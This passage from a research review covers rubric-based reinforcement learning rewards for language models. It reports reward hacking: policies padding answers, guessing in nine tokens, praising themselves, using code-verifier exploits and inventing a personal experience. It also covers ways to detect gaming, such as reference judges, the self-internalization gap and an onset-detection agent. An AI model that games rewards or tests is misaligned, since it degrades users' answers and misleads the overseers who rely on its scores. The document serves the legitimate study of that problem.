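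The researchers varied the reward in several ways to find out what caused the decline:

| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage | Length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Same criteria, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |
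| ProRubric with partial credit | 36.3 | 35.1 | 11,500 |
| ProRubric without failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 | 10,600 |
| Weighted sum, shorter answers | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
| Weighted sum, new weights | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |
| Weighted sum, strong KL penalty | 49.3 | 28.4 | 4,100 |

Grouping the criteria without changing their wording recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points of lost appropriateness. Having the judge read the whole checklist and give one overall score from 1 to 10 worked as well as ProRubric, without using groups. Giving partial credit within each ProRubric group also worked as well as requiring every criterion in the group to be met. The results are evidence against scoring criteria separately and adding them up, but they don't show that requiring every criterion is better than other alternatives, and the researchers don't claim that it is.

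Putting every criterion into one ProRubric group gave a similar appropriateness score (36.9) but lower coverage. In about two-thirds of the response groups sampled in training, every response received the same reward, so those groups provided no training signal for GRPO.

The results under the new weights are harder to reconcile with the researchers' explanation. The researchers tripled the weight of critical criteria, removed formatting and duplicate criteria, and penalised needless tests. If the original weights were roughly equal, these changes raised the critical criteria's share of the total from about 14% to 38%. It should then have been harder to compensate for failing critical criteria by meeting others, yet appropriateness did not improve. Even 38% may be too little, or the policy may have included the critical advice but buried it under other material.

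Halving the response limit made answers 42% shorter and barely changed appropriateness. The shorter answers scored lower than ProRubric's longer ones, so length alone can't explain the decline. But they were still more than twice as long as the base model's, so the test doesn't show what would happen at that length.

The researchers also tried a KL penalty, which penalises divergence from the base model. Weak penalties reduced coverage without restoring appropriateness. The strongest penalty restored most of the appropriateness but left a coverage gain of only 1.8 points. ProRubric worked well with a moderate penalty, scoring 48.0 on appropriateness and 30.5 on coverage, with answers of about 4,900 characters. The researchers had predicted that ProRubric would lead the sum by at least 5 points under the strongest penalty, but it led by 4.3.

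They also trained the base model to imitate responses released with RubricHub, each the best of six by rubric score. The model's appropriateness score rose to 66.3, so the prompts and example answers weren't the problem. The result is weaker evidence that the criteria are sound, because picking the best of six responses exploits a rubric's gaps far less than 300 steps of reinforcement learning does. Imitation also lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's score on a set of graduate-level science questions by 12 points.

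ProRubric reduces the damage but doesn't prevent it. Its appropriateness score is 36.8, still well below the base model's 54.1, although the base model's answers meet fewer of the conversation-specific criteria. When judging without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred ProRubric's medical answers to the base model's in most decided pairs, but GPT-5.6-luna preferred the base model's in 80%. The same model also wrote ProRubric's groups and graded the results. This overlap probably had little effect, because using a different writer for the groups changed appropriateness by less than two points.

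### Science, dialogue and writing

The researchers repeated the comparison in three other domains, with 200 test prompts in each. They measured appropriateness with four general criteria: whether a response dealt with the main request first, fitted the user's situation, avoided unhelpful or repeated material, and separated supported claims from uncertain ones. The last two columns come from the edit test and show how much the weighted sum rose when an edit named an item or added substance that no one had requested.

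| Domain | Change with weighted sum | Change with ProRubric | Reward for naming | Reward for added substance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | −15.6 | +7.3 | +22.7 |
| Science | −11.2 | −3.7 | −0.8 | +10.8 |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | −0.3 | +2.4 | +17.9 |
| Writing | +16.0 | +24.3 | +1.3 | +18.9 |

Medicine had the largest decline and the largest reward for empty mentions. Science criteria often require a derivation, so the policy earned nothing for just naming an item and had to add real content. Its science answers became more complete but less focused. They addressed the main request slightly more often than before, so the loss in science did not come from omitting the decisive point.

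Regrouping alone also did less in science. Grouping the original wording, giving one overall score and rewriting each criterion separately each recovered at most 3.2 points, compared with 7.5 for ProRubric. Most of the benefit there came from grouping and rewriting the criteria together.

Under the weighted sum, quality improved in writing and fell in dialogue, even though added material earned a higher reward in writing. The edit test therefore doesn't reliably predict harm. The researchers suggest that writing policies may work new material into the text instead of appending it, but they leave the question open. When they tested the two placements at similar lengths, both received similar rewards.

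The weighted sum also improved the average over seven benchmarks from 39.2 to 45.6, and ProRubric reached 46.9. On ResearchQA, which tests how thoroughly a model answers research questions, ProRubric did slightly worse than the weighted sum. A reward for breadth may work better for a user who wants an exhaustive list.

### Missing criteria or compensation?

Mahmoud and colleagues attributed a similar decline to what their rubrics left out. A further experiment in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* allows a rough comparison of the two explanations. The researchers added one criterion to every rubric, requiring the response to answer the question, stay within its scope and suit the person asking.

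| Training reward | Without the added criterion | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 34.2 |
| One overall score | 36.7 | 44.1 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 43.1 |

Under the weighted sum, the new criterion improved appropriateness by 8.2 points, compared with 8.9 for regrouping the original criteria. ProRubric and the new criterion together recovered 17.1 of the 28.1 lost points. Each explanation therefore accounts for only part of the decline. Some of the rest may come from compensation between groups and from mistaken credit by the training judge.

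The comparison somewhat favours the missing criterion, because its wording is close to what the physician criteria test. The criterion also seems to have worked mainly by discouraging extra material. The training judge failed 54% of the base model's answers on it, 82% after the researchers added rubric terms to the answers, but only 57% after they deleted the key sentence.

ProRubric's failure clauses also add some missing criteria, since they forbid things the original checklist did not mention. Grouping the original criteria without rewording them tests compensation more cleanly, and it produces a smaller benefit than ProRubric as a whole.

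The two general criteria that Ryu and colleagues added helped much less. The new criterion here may have been easier to learn from because nearly half of the base model's answers already passed it.

### When an easy reward displaces a hard one

Compensation is easier to see when there are only two or three rewards. In *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics with equal rewards for a correct answer, the right format and acceptable length. As the policy learned to write short, well-formatted wrong answers, the total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 out of 3 between steps 35 and 40, while the accuracy reward fell from 0.258 to 0.090.

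Average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks fell from 55.9% before training to 37.5%. A method that shifts weight towards rewards that are lagging, unstable or no longer improving raised it to 60.7%. The problem was much milder when the rewards tended to rise together, as helpfulness, correctness and coherence did. For those three rewards, fixed weights raised the average score from 57.9 to 78.9, and adaptive weights added only 0.6.

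*Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result for a simplified policy with two main options. One always earns an easy reward, and the other pursues a hard reward but sometimes fails. If the rule treats the rewards alike and gives credit for earning either one, average GRPO training ends with the policy choosing the easy reward, even if it initially prefers the hard one.

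They also trained Qwen3-4B on hard mathematics problems with one reward for correctness and another for using fewer than 200 tokens. The model solved 63.4% of problems within four attempts when trained on correctness alone, but only 22.0% when trained on the sum of the two rewards. In the second case, its answers averaged nine tokens and contained little more than a guess.

Reducing the brevity reward to a tenth of the total did not help. When every answer in a group is wrong, GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the group's rewards cancels the low weight, so a short answer gets the same advantage whether brevity is weighted at 0.1 or 1.

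Requiring answers to be both correct and short also failed, and the policy solved only 21.9% of problems. Long correct solutions earned nothing, while very short guesses were occasionally right and so earned the reward. Requiring all the criteria at once can therefore reward a shortcut if the policy can meet them more easily by luck than by doing the task.

The rule that worked best gave credit for brevity only after correctness. If $c$ and $b$ are 1 when an answer is correct and brief, and 0 otherwise, the reward is

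$$R = \frac{c\,(1+b)}{2}$$

A correct answer earns the full reward if it is short and half if it is long, while a wrong answer earns nothing. The policy trained this way solved 58.1% of problems, with answers 44% shorter than after training on correctness alone. The method assumes that one reward deserves priority, which is clear in mathematics but less so in a rubric with 30 criteria.

### Credit that depends on another criterion

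Some criteria make sense only if a response has met another one. For example, explaining what to tell the ambulance service has little value if the response never advises calling an ambulance. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls it false credit propagation when a reward or penalty counts even though the condition it depends on doesn't hold.

Their method, GEAR, uses a language model to mark dependencies between the criteria before training. A prerequisite may be weak or strong. An activation condition determines whether a criterion applies at all. For instance, a penalty for omitting a note about medical uncertainty might apply only if the response gives clinical advice. GEAR then adjusts the judge's estimate $p_i$ that criterion $i$ holds:

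$$\hat q_i = p_i \prod_j \left(\hat q_j + (1-\hat q_j)\,\lambda_{ji}\right)$$

The product covers the criteria that $i$ depends on, and $\lambda_{ji}$ is the share of credit that remains if condition $j$ fails. This share is 0.6 for a weak prerequisite, 0.2 for a strong one and 0 for an activation condition. The reward is the weighted sum of the adjusted values.

Suppose the judge assigns a probability of 0.9 that a response explains what to tell the ambulance service, but only 0.1 that it advises calling an ambulance. If the advice is a strong prerequisite, credit for the explanation falls from 0.9 to 0.9 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2), or about 0.25.

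Lv and colleagues compared GEAR with an ordinary weighted sum on medicine, writing and legal reasoning. The average score rose from 66.4 to 72.6 for Qwen2.5-7B and from 66.6 to 73.9 for Llama-3.1-8B. In a blind comparison of 250 pairs of answers, people preferred GEAR's answer in 73% of the pairs that weren't ties. These tests measured how well answers satisfied the rubrics as a whole, so they don't show whether policies got the most important decision right more often.

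Removing all credit when a prerequisite failed did worse than the plain sum, averaging about 64 for both models. Judges' errors are a likely reason. If a judge wrongly rejects 5% of the criteria that responses meet, a response that meets all eight criteria in a group has only a 66% chance of passing a strict rule that requires all of them. On cases labelled by people, GEAR kept 65% of the credit that responses deserved, while the strict rule kept 23%.

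Lv and colleagues also wrote the dependencies into the criteria and then used an ordinary sum. This raised the average over both models from 66.5 to 70.2, compared with 73.3 for GEAR. Clearer criteria provided more than half of the improvement, and changing the aggregation provided the rest. GEAR can't make up for a criterion that is missing from the rubric.

### Essential criteria as a gate

A simpler option is to decide in advance which criteria are essential. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in RLR3, a method for training models to answer questions about images. Each rubric labels its criteria as essential or additional. The reward is zero if the response fails any essential criterion or only partly meets two or more of them. Otherwise it is a weighted sum of the scores on all the criteria. If advice to call an ambulance were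 essential in the chest-pain example, a response that left it out would get zero reward, whatever other advice it gave.

*CARE* (2026) applies a similar veto to known forms of gaming. A response that violates any anti-gaming criterion receives zero total reward. In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026), a detected exploit cancels any positive preference reward, but avoiding the exploit earns nothing extra, so the detector doesn't give the policy another way to earn reward.

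Yu and colleagues trained the same model on three collections of questions and compared RLR3 with RLVR, which rewarded only the final answer. The average over 15 benchmarks was 73.5 before training:

| Training questions | RLVR | RLR3 |
|---|---|---|
| ViRL | 76.4 | 77.7 |
| OpenMMR | 76.4 | 78.1 |
| DeepVision | 77.4 | 78.2 |

The gains are modest but appear in all three collections. They can't be credited to the gate alone, because RLR3 also added criteria, changed how the verifier checks them and rescaled the scores within each group of responses. Its strict rule may also suit these tasks better than it suits medical advice. Programs could check about 61% of the criteria in the data used to train its judge, and the trained judge scored 95% of criteria correctly, so mistaken rejections were less likely to erase a deserved reward.

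## When does training on many criteria improve the intended behaviour?

Training on many criteria can produce answers that experts prefer, as well as higher scores. In one study, machine-learning researchers preferred the trained model's research plans to the base model's in 70% of comparisons, though they found the trained model's plans harder to carry out.

How convincing such a result is depends on who judged the answers and by what criteria. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* points out that testing a policy only on the kind of rubric used in training can't reveal compensation. If the training judge also grades the test, its mistakes carry over into the test scores. Human ratings, answer keys and criteria written by other people are better evidence because they are less likely to share the training reward's faults.

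### Rubrics in medicine and science

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B on about 20,000 prompts in medicine and another 20,000 in science. Language models wrote the rubrics from reference answers, with an average of 7.5 criteria per prompt. GPT-4o-mini judged the responses during training. In one version the reward was the usual weighted sum, and in the other the judge read the whole rubric and gave a single score from 1 to 10.

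The main baseline used the same judge and scale, but no rubric. Giving the judge a rubric improved results by up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science. These are relative gains, so a 7% gain would raise an accuracy of 35% to about 37.5%.

The smaller gain, on GPQA-Diamond, is more convincing because that test has an answer key, so padding earns nothing. However, Gunjal and colleagues chose their science prompts to match its subjects, and their error bars cover repeated tests of each model, not repeated training. Physicians wrote HealthBench's criteria, but GPT-4o-mini graded both the training and test answers, so the HealthBench gain may include mistaken credit. Part of it is probably real, since HealthBench scores also rose under GPT-4.1's grading when Mahmoud and colleagues trained the same model with the same judge.

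They also trained policies on 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested them on 1,000 others:

| Training signal | HealthBench score (%) |
|---|---|
| Imitation of expert answers | 20.4 |
| Overall mark, no rubric | 23.9 |
| Overall mark, judge sees a reference answer | 31.7 |
| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0 |
| Model-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9 |
| Physician-written rubric | 34.8 |

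Showing the judge a reference answer improved results over a plain score by about two-thirds as much as the best rubric did. Much of the rubric's benefit therefore comes from telling the judge what a good answer contains, and the list of criteria adds some more.

*Rubrics on Trial* (2026) tested policies further from their training data. Three policies trained on general chat improved on the hard subset of HealthBench, where GPT-4.1 graded answers against the physicians' criteria. This is better evidence of a general skill, although longer answers can also raise HealthBench scores.

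### Checklists for everyday requests

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan, Sun et al., 2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct using 130,000 requests from real conversations with chatbots. A larger model, Qwen2.5-72B, wrote a checklist for each request by looking at responses of varying quality and listing the ways they could fail. The smaller model then wrote two responses to each request, and the larger model scored them on the checklist, with help from programs where possible. Direct preference optimization trained the smaller model towards the higher-scoring response.

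This method gives a policy less opportunity for gaming than GRPO does. The pairs were fixed before training, so training couldn't reinforce new kinds of responses that misled the judge.

| Source of preferences | IFEval, strict | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 72.5 | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 33.5 |
| Checklists | 72.6 | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 36.2 |
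| Same judge, no checklist | 68.9 | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 28.8 |
| Skywork reward model | 68.0 | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 44.8 |

The second and third rows use the same judge and requests, so the difference between them comes mainly from the checklists. Other researchers wrote the tests, which makes the gains more credible than a higher score on the training checklists would be. On FollowBench, the score rose most for content constraints, from 60.0% to 66.4%.

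The paper's title overstates its results, since the Skywork reward model did far better than the checklists on AlpacaEval and slightly better on Arena-Hard. Both tests use judge models for scoring, and no one rated the trained policy by hand. Adjusting AlpacaEval for answer length also reduces the checklists' gain from 2.7 points to 0.9.

In early trials of checklist training, the policy sometimes gamed the reward by writing an overview of a response instead of the response itself. Viswanathan and colleagues then added a criterion with the maximum weight to every checklist, requiring the response to address the request directly.

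In the instruction-following experiments, policies learned to satisfy constraints while their answers got worse. Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, improved both constraint satisfaction and answer quality. Their reward combines programs that check exact constraints, a rubric for the prompt's other requirements and a judge's overall mark. They trained four policies for about 800 steps, and all four improved on both IFBench and Arena-Hard. For example, Qwen3-4B rose from 29.4 to 35.9 on IFBench and from 14.7 to 22.0 on Arena-Hard. The Arena-Hard gain is less certain, because Wang and colleagues found that Arena-Hard can fail to detect gaming.

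### Rubrics for writing and empathy

Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) applied the approach to creative writing and emotional conversation in *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*. They assembled more than 10,000 rubrics from people and models, then trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on only about 5,000 examples. Its average on seven benchmarks rose from 65.3 to 70.5. One benchmark, Judgemark, rose 13 points and accounted for more than a third of that gain, while the other six rose by an average of 3.9 points.

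The policy showed no overall gain on tests with answer keys and code tests. It improved on a mathematics competition, from 77.5% to 81.7%, but fell from 63.0% to 60.4% on GPQA-Diamond and from 63.8% to 59.4% on programming problems. The training wasn't meant to improve these skills, so the results show only that the policy largely kept them. Huang and colleagues compared the policy with its base model and with DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model, but not with the same model trained on another reward, so the benchmark gains can't show how much the rubrics contributed. They also collected human ratings, and say that standard benchmarks did not consistently reflect them.

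One of their examples shows why such ratings are needed. A style rubric rewards plain narration, with short sentences and restrained emotion. A user asked the model when it had felt most alive. The base model explained that it doesn't have such experiences, but the trained model described a solo trek through the Swiss Alps in ornate prose. Huang and colleagues present the new style as more human-like, but the answer is untrue and lacks the plainness the rubric is meant to reward.

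### What experts preferred

The best human evidence comes from *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, 2025), which trained Qwen3-30B-A3B to write a research plan for a given goal. Each goal had a rubric of ten criteria, which another model had extracted from a published paper on that goal. The policy never saw the rubric or the paper.

A frozen copy of the base model graded the plans. For each criterion, it checked the relevant part of the plan against seven general guidelines, which cover faults such as vagueness, overlooked flaws and needless cost. The plan earned credit for that criterion only if the grader found no breaches. A plan of more than 750 words lost one point, the same amount it could gain by meeting every criterion.

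Twenty-five machine-learning experts then compared the trained policy's plans with the base model's for 100 goals, with three experts per goal. The work took 225 hours.

| Question | Trained policy preferred (%) |
|---|---|
| More useful overall | 70.0 |
| Better addresses the requirements | 77.1 |
| More thorough investigation | 72.5 |
| Likely to produce better results | 73.4 |
| Clearer to carry out | 43.7 |
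| Fewer unnecessary steps | 36.4 |

The average overall mark rose from 7.31 to 7.89 out of 10. The experts judged how useful a plan would be to a graduate student, so a grader's mistaken verdicts on the rubric can't explain the result. But the last two rows show a milder form of the problem seen in the medical experiments, where policies gained coverage by adding material. Nobody carried out the plans, so the study doesn't establish that they lead to better research.

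Goel and colleagues used only model judges for their medical plans and for preprints in other sciences, and measured relative gains of 12% to 22%. In machine learning, however, the model judges' majority verdict agreed only modestly with the experts' (a Cohen's kappa of 0.30, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

Other human evaluations are narrower. In *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), people compared 30 pairs of research reports without knowing which system had written each one. They preferred the rubric-trained policy's reports on all three qualities they rated, but the policy was compared with a rival system, not its own base model. In *ConRub-Med* (2026), two medical experts rated the criteria instead of the policy's answers. They found the paper's criteria more clinically relevant than those from a single model, but this doesn't show that training on them produced better advice.

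### Errors among the highest-scoring answers

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, argue that a reward needs to be accurate mainly among the best responses. Their theory assumes that training penalises divergence from the base model. The ideal policy then multiplies the base model's probability for each response by a factor proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the reward and a smaller $\beta$ means a weaker penalty. With $\beta$ at 0.05, the factor for a response with a reward of 1 is about 22,000 times the factor for one with a reward of 0.5. The policy therefore almost never writes low-scoring responses, so it makes little difference whether the reward ranks them correctly.

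Suppose that true quality and reward are both spread evenly from 0 to 1 over the base model's responses. Let $q(u)$ be the true quality of a response with reward $u$. Zhang and colleagues show that the policy's average quality $\bar q$ is then a weighted average, in which the weight $w(u)$ grows exponentially with the reward:

$$\bar q = \int_0^1 w(u)\,q(u)\,du, \qquad w(u) = \frac{e^{u/\beta}}{\int_0^1 e^{v/\beta}\,dv}$$

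The base model's average is 0.5. The formula gives these averages for a correct reward and for rewards that put half of the responses in reverse order:

| Optimisation | Correct reward | Worst half reversed | Best half reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak ($\beta = 0.5$) | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Moderate ($\beta = 0.2$) | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| Strong ($\beta = 0.05$) | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.55 |

Reversing the worst half soon stops mattering. Reversing the best half produces over-optimisation.

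The formula gives the most weight to responses with a high reward, whatever their true quality. A one-word answer that earns full marks is therefore also an error among the most heavily weighted responses, and learning to separate excellent answers from good ones wouldn't correct it. The theory also assumes that equally good responses always earn the same reward, so it doesn't cover rewards that favour harmless padding.

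To make rubrics more accurate for the best responses, Zhang and colleagues score a pool of strong responses with the current rubric and take the top two. GPT-4.1 identifies what distinguishes them and revises the rubric to include it, and the process repeats. In one medical example, two strong answers were tied until GPT-4.1 added a criterion that only one of them met, which required urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis.

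They trained Qwen3-8B-Base with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. Wins are against Qwen3-8B, a version of the same model that its developers had already trained to reason:

| Training | Medical wins (%) | HealthBench (%) | Finance wins (%) | PRBench-Finance (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 10.8 | 17.2 | 5.8 | 17.4 |
| Imitation of strong responses | 25.8 | 30.0 | 26.0 | 22.2 |
| Original rubrics | 21.7 | 30.0 | 37.2 | 26.9 |
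| Refined on one weaker pair | 22.4 | 29.1 | 39.1 | 26.9 |
| Refined on four strong, varied pairs | 34.4 | 35.1 | 49.6 | 30.2 |

GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and decided which responses won, a deliberate choice to give the rubric writer and the final judge the same preferences. The wins therefore don't show what people would prefer. HealthBench and PRBench are stronger evidence because professionals wrote their criteria. In medicine, the original rubrics did no better on HealthBench than simple imitation, so the improvement there came from refining them.

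Refining the rubrics delayed over-optimisation but did not prevent it. Performance peaked early and fell quickly with the original rubrics, but declined only late in training with the refined ones. The refined rubrics were still inaccurate when comparing strong responses. Their scores matched GPT-4.1's preference in 47.9% of such pairs, up from 40.3%, with ties counted as errors.

### Loopholes that models did not exploit

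Sometimes a policy doesn't learn to game a faulty reward even when researchers want it to. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes an environment of about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit. Each type has its own faulty verifier, and a secure verifier checks whether a program really works. Some exploits only need a particular string in a comment, while others require the program to alter the test inputs. The problem descriptions contain hints about the exploits.

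The research group tried many kinds of reinforcement learning on Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. The models learned to use exploits very slowly or not at all unless the prompt told them to look for exploits. In one run, the gap between the faulty and secure verifiers' rewards grew about a fifth as fast as the reward itself. That gap overstates the amount of deliberate-looking exploitation, because some of it came from genuine but buggy attempts that passed weak tests.

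These results show that a loophole doesn't always lead to gaming within a training run of practical length. They are consistent with the two CHERRL settings in which no gaming appeared, and with the evidence that a policy must produce an exploit before training can reinforce it. They don't show that the reward was safe, since longer training or a different model might have led to gaming.

A follow-up test suggests that the choice of model matters. EleutherAI trained models to imitate examples of 13 of 26 exploit types and tested them on the rest. When told to look for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35%. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS still used exploits in about 25% of cases and Qwen in fewer than 5%. Qwen models did cheat in Countdown-Code, however. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, found exploit rates from 0% to 13.9% among 13 models from four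 companies on tasks that involve tools.

### Conditions that recur in the successes

The condition with the strongest support is that the judge applies the criteria accurately. Mahmoud and colleagues changed only the judge and found that incorrectly awarded credit grew with the weak judge but not with the strong one. Accuracy isn't sufficient, because even the policies trained with the strong judge produced worse answers according to other judges, who compared them without the rubric. A strong judge isn't necessary for every gain either, since Gunjal and colleagues improved results on an answer-key test with GPT-4o-mini as the judge.

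Moderate evidence supports using criteria that a response can't meet just by mentioning them. In a smaller experiment by Goel and colleagues, Claude 4 Sonnet judged that Qwen3-4B's plans met 12.0% of criteria before training and 29.7% after training with the full reward. When the training grader checked only whether a plan addressed each criterion, the plans met 19.8%. This comparison favours the full reward, because Claude applied the same general guidelines that it used. The Rubric Reward Model's success against miracle steps also supports such criteria, but they help only if the judge enforces them.

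Basing criteria on a good answer or on expert knowledge also helps, although the evidence comes mostly from rubric-scored tests. *ClinAlign* (2026) reports that training on physician-edited rubrics produced better policies than training on the unedited drafts. Physicians don't have to write every rubric, since in Gunjal and colleagues' comparison, model-written rubrics based on reference answers did slightly better than physician-written ones.

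The case for limited training is mixed. Goel and colleagues used the policy from step 100 because Claude's scores stopped following the training reward after about step 120. In *Autorubric* (2026), a short run on a few hundred prompts with expert-written criteria raised the rubric score on a separate set of prompts from 0.756 to 0.795 and made answers 33% shorter. The researchers also used that separate set to choose the best version of the policy, so the gain is probably somewhat inflated. Longer training isn't always harmful, as Weng and colleagues' policies still outperformed their base models after about 800 steps. Stopping early helps only if the reward tracks the intended behaviour at the start of training, which depends on the task as well as the rubric. For example, the same weighted sum improved writing but harmed medical answers.

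## How can gaming be detected and reduced during training?

Developers can detect some gaming by comparing the training reward with a second measure, and reduce it by changing what the reward checks. Both depend on a trustworthy measure of quality, but in one experiment two capable judges reached nearly opposite conclusions about the same science answers. The best-documented remedy hides a random part of the rubric at each training step, which slows the decline in quality but doesn't stop it.

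### Reading two scores together

The training reward can't reveal gaming, because gaming raises it just as real improvement does. After 600 steps in Yang and colleagues' science runs, two policies of the same size met 89.5% and 88.3% of the criteria according to the training judge, GPT-4o-mini, but 46.0% and 53.4% according to the reference judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Adding a second judge as a reference helps detect gaming. A fall in the reference score while the training reward rises is better evidence of gaming than a gap between the two scores, because neither a fixed bias nor a difference in sensitivity can produce that pattern. A gap may exist because one judge is stricter, and it can widen even when the improvement is real. If the reference judge responds half as strongly to every improvement, a real gain that adds 20 points to the training reward adds only 10 to the reference score.

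The reference judge's score can fall even while the content of the policy's answers improves, if the judge has a bias that depends on the policy's behaviour. For example, it may dislike long answers while the policy's answers are growing longer. Yang and colleagues therefore also examined the answers themselves and how the judges disagreed. Late in ordinary training, the answers consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every science answer ran to the length limit. The judges' disagreements were also one-sided. GPT-4o-mini rejected no more than 3.1% of the criteria that the reference judge accepted, but credited about 40% of those that the reference judge rejected.

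### The self-internalization gap

Regular grading by a strong judge is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues propose the self-internalization gap, a signal that needs no judge. It compares the policy's behaviour with and without access to the rubric.

At each checkpoint, the researchers add the rubric to the policy's instructions and have it write ten answers to each of 300 test prompts. They then use the same policy to calculate how likely each of those answers is with the rubric and without it. If $\ell$ is the average log-probability per token and $o_j$ is one of the $N$ answers, the gap is

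$$\Delta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\left[\ell_{\text{without}}(o_j) - \ell_{\text{with}}(o_j)\right]$$

The gap is normally negative, because answers written with the rubric in the prompt are less likely without it. If a typical token has a probability of 0.5 with the rubric and 0.25 without it, the gap is ln 0.25 − ln 0.5, or about −0.69. If training raises the second probability to 0.4, the gap narrows to about −0.22, which means the policy now answers an ordinary prompt more as it would if the prompt included the rubric.

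When the base models could read the rubric, the panel of three frontier judges scored their answers 0.75 in medicine and 0.65 in science. No policy trained with the weak judge reached those scores without the rubric at any checkpoint. Scores with the rubric stayed between 0.75 and 0.83 in medicine and between 0.65 and 0.69 in science throughout those runs, so a drop in these scores can't explain any narrowing of the gap between scores with and without the rubric.

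Gaming probably stops the gap from closing because it makes the two kinds of answer less alike. Rewards from a lenient judge can train a policy to give answers that only nearly meet the rubric's criteria, whereas a policy shown the rubric gives answers aimed at meeting them.

In the four main runs, the gap's correlation with the panel's score was between 0.91 and 0.97. Any two quantities that rise during training will be correlated, so the turning points are better evidence. With the weak judge, the gap closed for part of training and then levelled off or widened, while with the strong judge it kept closing until the end. In every run, the gap was narrowest within 100 steps of the panel score's peak. The training reward was highest at or near the final checkpoint in every run, so it never indicated that training should stop earlier.

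The signal also worked for larger policies trained with the weak judge in medicine. It indicated the same checkpoint as the panel for the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models, and one 75 steps too early for the 32-billion-parameter model. Stopping at these checkpoints left the panel score at most 0.13% below its peak, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% for stopping where the training reward peaked. The benefit was small because the panel score fell only slightly after its peak. It might be much larger in a run like Yang and colleagues' science experiment, where the reference score fell by almost a third, but nobody has tested the signal there.

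Longer answers don't explain these results. Medical answers grew more with the weak judge (to 4.1 times their original length) than with the strong one (2.8 times), yet the gap closed more steadily with the strong judge.

The more serious limitation is that the signal measures progress towards the rubric, so it can't reveal what the rubric leaves out. In the strong-judge medical run, the gap was still closing near the end of training, but the resulting policy's answers lost to the base model's on 78.4% of prompts when the panel judged without a rubric.

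### Dating the onset from training logs

A developer who knows when gaming began can return to an earlier checkpoint. Wang and colleagues built an agent to find that point and tested it on the six CHERRL runs in which gaming occurred. The agent is a language model with tools for reading training logs, running calculations and keeping track of hypotheses. It has access to the prompts, responses, rubrics and total reward at each step, but not the clean score or the added bonus. It usually compares early answers with late ones, identifies a likely shortcut, counts how often it appears at different checkpoints, then searches more closely where the count rises.

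The table compares the agent with two alternatives that use the same model, Qwen3.5-plus. One is a general coding assistant. The other is a fixed monitor that reads three answers at each of 16 evenly spaced steps.

| Run | Reference onset (range) | Detection agent | Coding assistant | Fixed monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, tone | 68 (68–79) | 75 | 91 | Missed |
| HealthBench, words | 91 (91–95) | 86 | 96 | Missed |
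| VerInstruct, words | 116 (115–161) | 132 | 220 | 169 |
| VerInstruct, format | 301 (301–443) | 383 | 341 | 283 |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 460 (460–466) | 454 | 474 | Missed |
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 478 (478–492) | 482 | 490 | 332 |

The agent's date falls within the reference range in four runs and is five or six steps early in the other two. The agent costs about five cents per run. The fixed monitor costs a third of a cent but missed half the cases, and also giving it the reward did not help. The monitor judges each step in isolation, but many shortcuts look harmless until a reader compares answers from different stages of training.

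The test was easier than real monitoring. The agent had the complete log, so it could work backwards from late answers in which the shortcut was obvious. Each run had a single added bias towards a recognisable feature, while policies trained with ordinary weak judges often write plausible answers that nearly meet a criterion. Every run also contained gaming, so the test couldn't measure how often the agent would raise a false alarm.

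The agent sometimes identified when gaming began but misidentified the shortcut. In the HealthBench self-praise run, a version using another Qwen model located the start of gaming to within one step, but described the shortcut as a format template. A developer could use that result to choose an earlier checkpoint, but might fix the wrong part of the reward.

### When reference judges disagree

The self-internalization gap looks reliable because it agrees with a panel of models, and most of the evidence about gaming rests on similar judges. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* shows how far two of them can differ. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.6-luna to compare the base model's answers with those of policies trained on the weighted sum, without a rubric. The table gives the percentage of decided pairs in which each judge preferred the base model:

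| Domain | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.6-luna |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 65.7 | 93.6 |
| Science | 1.2 | 90.3 |
| Dialogue | 24.3 | 44.9 |
| Writing | 0.0 | 1.4 |

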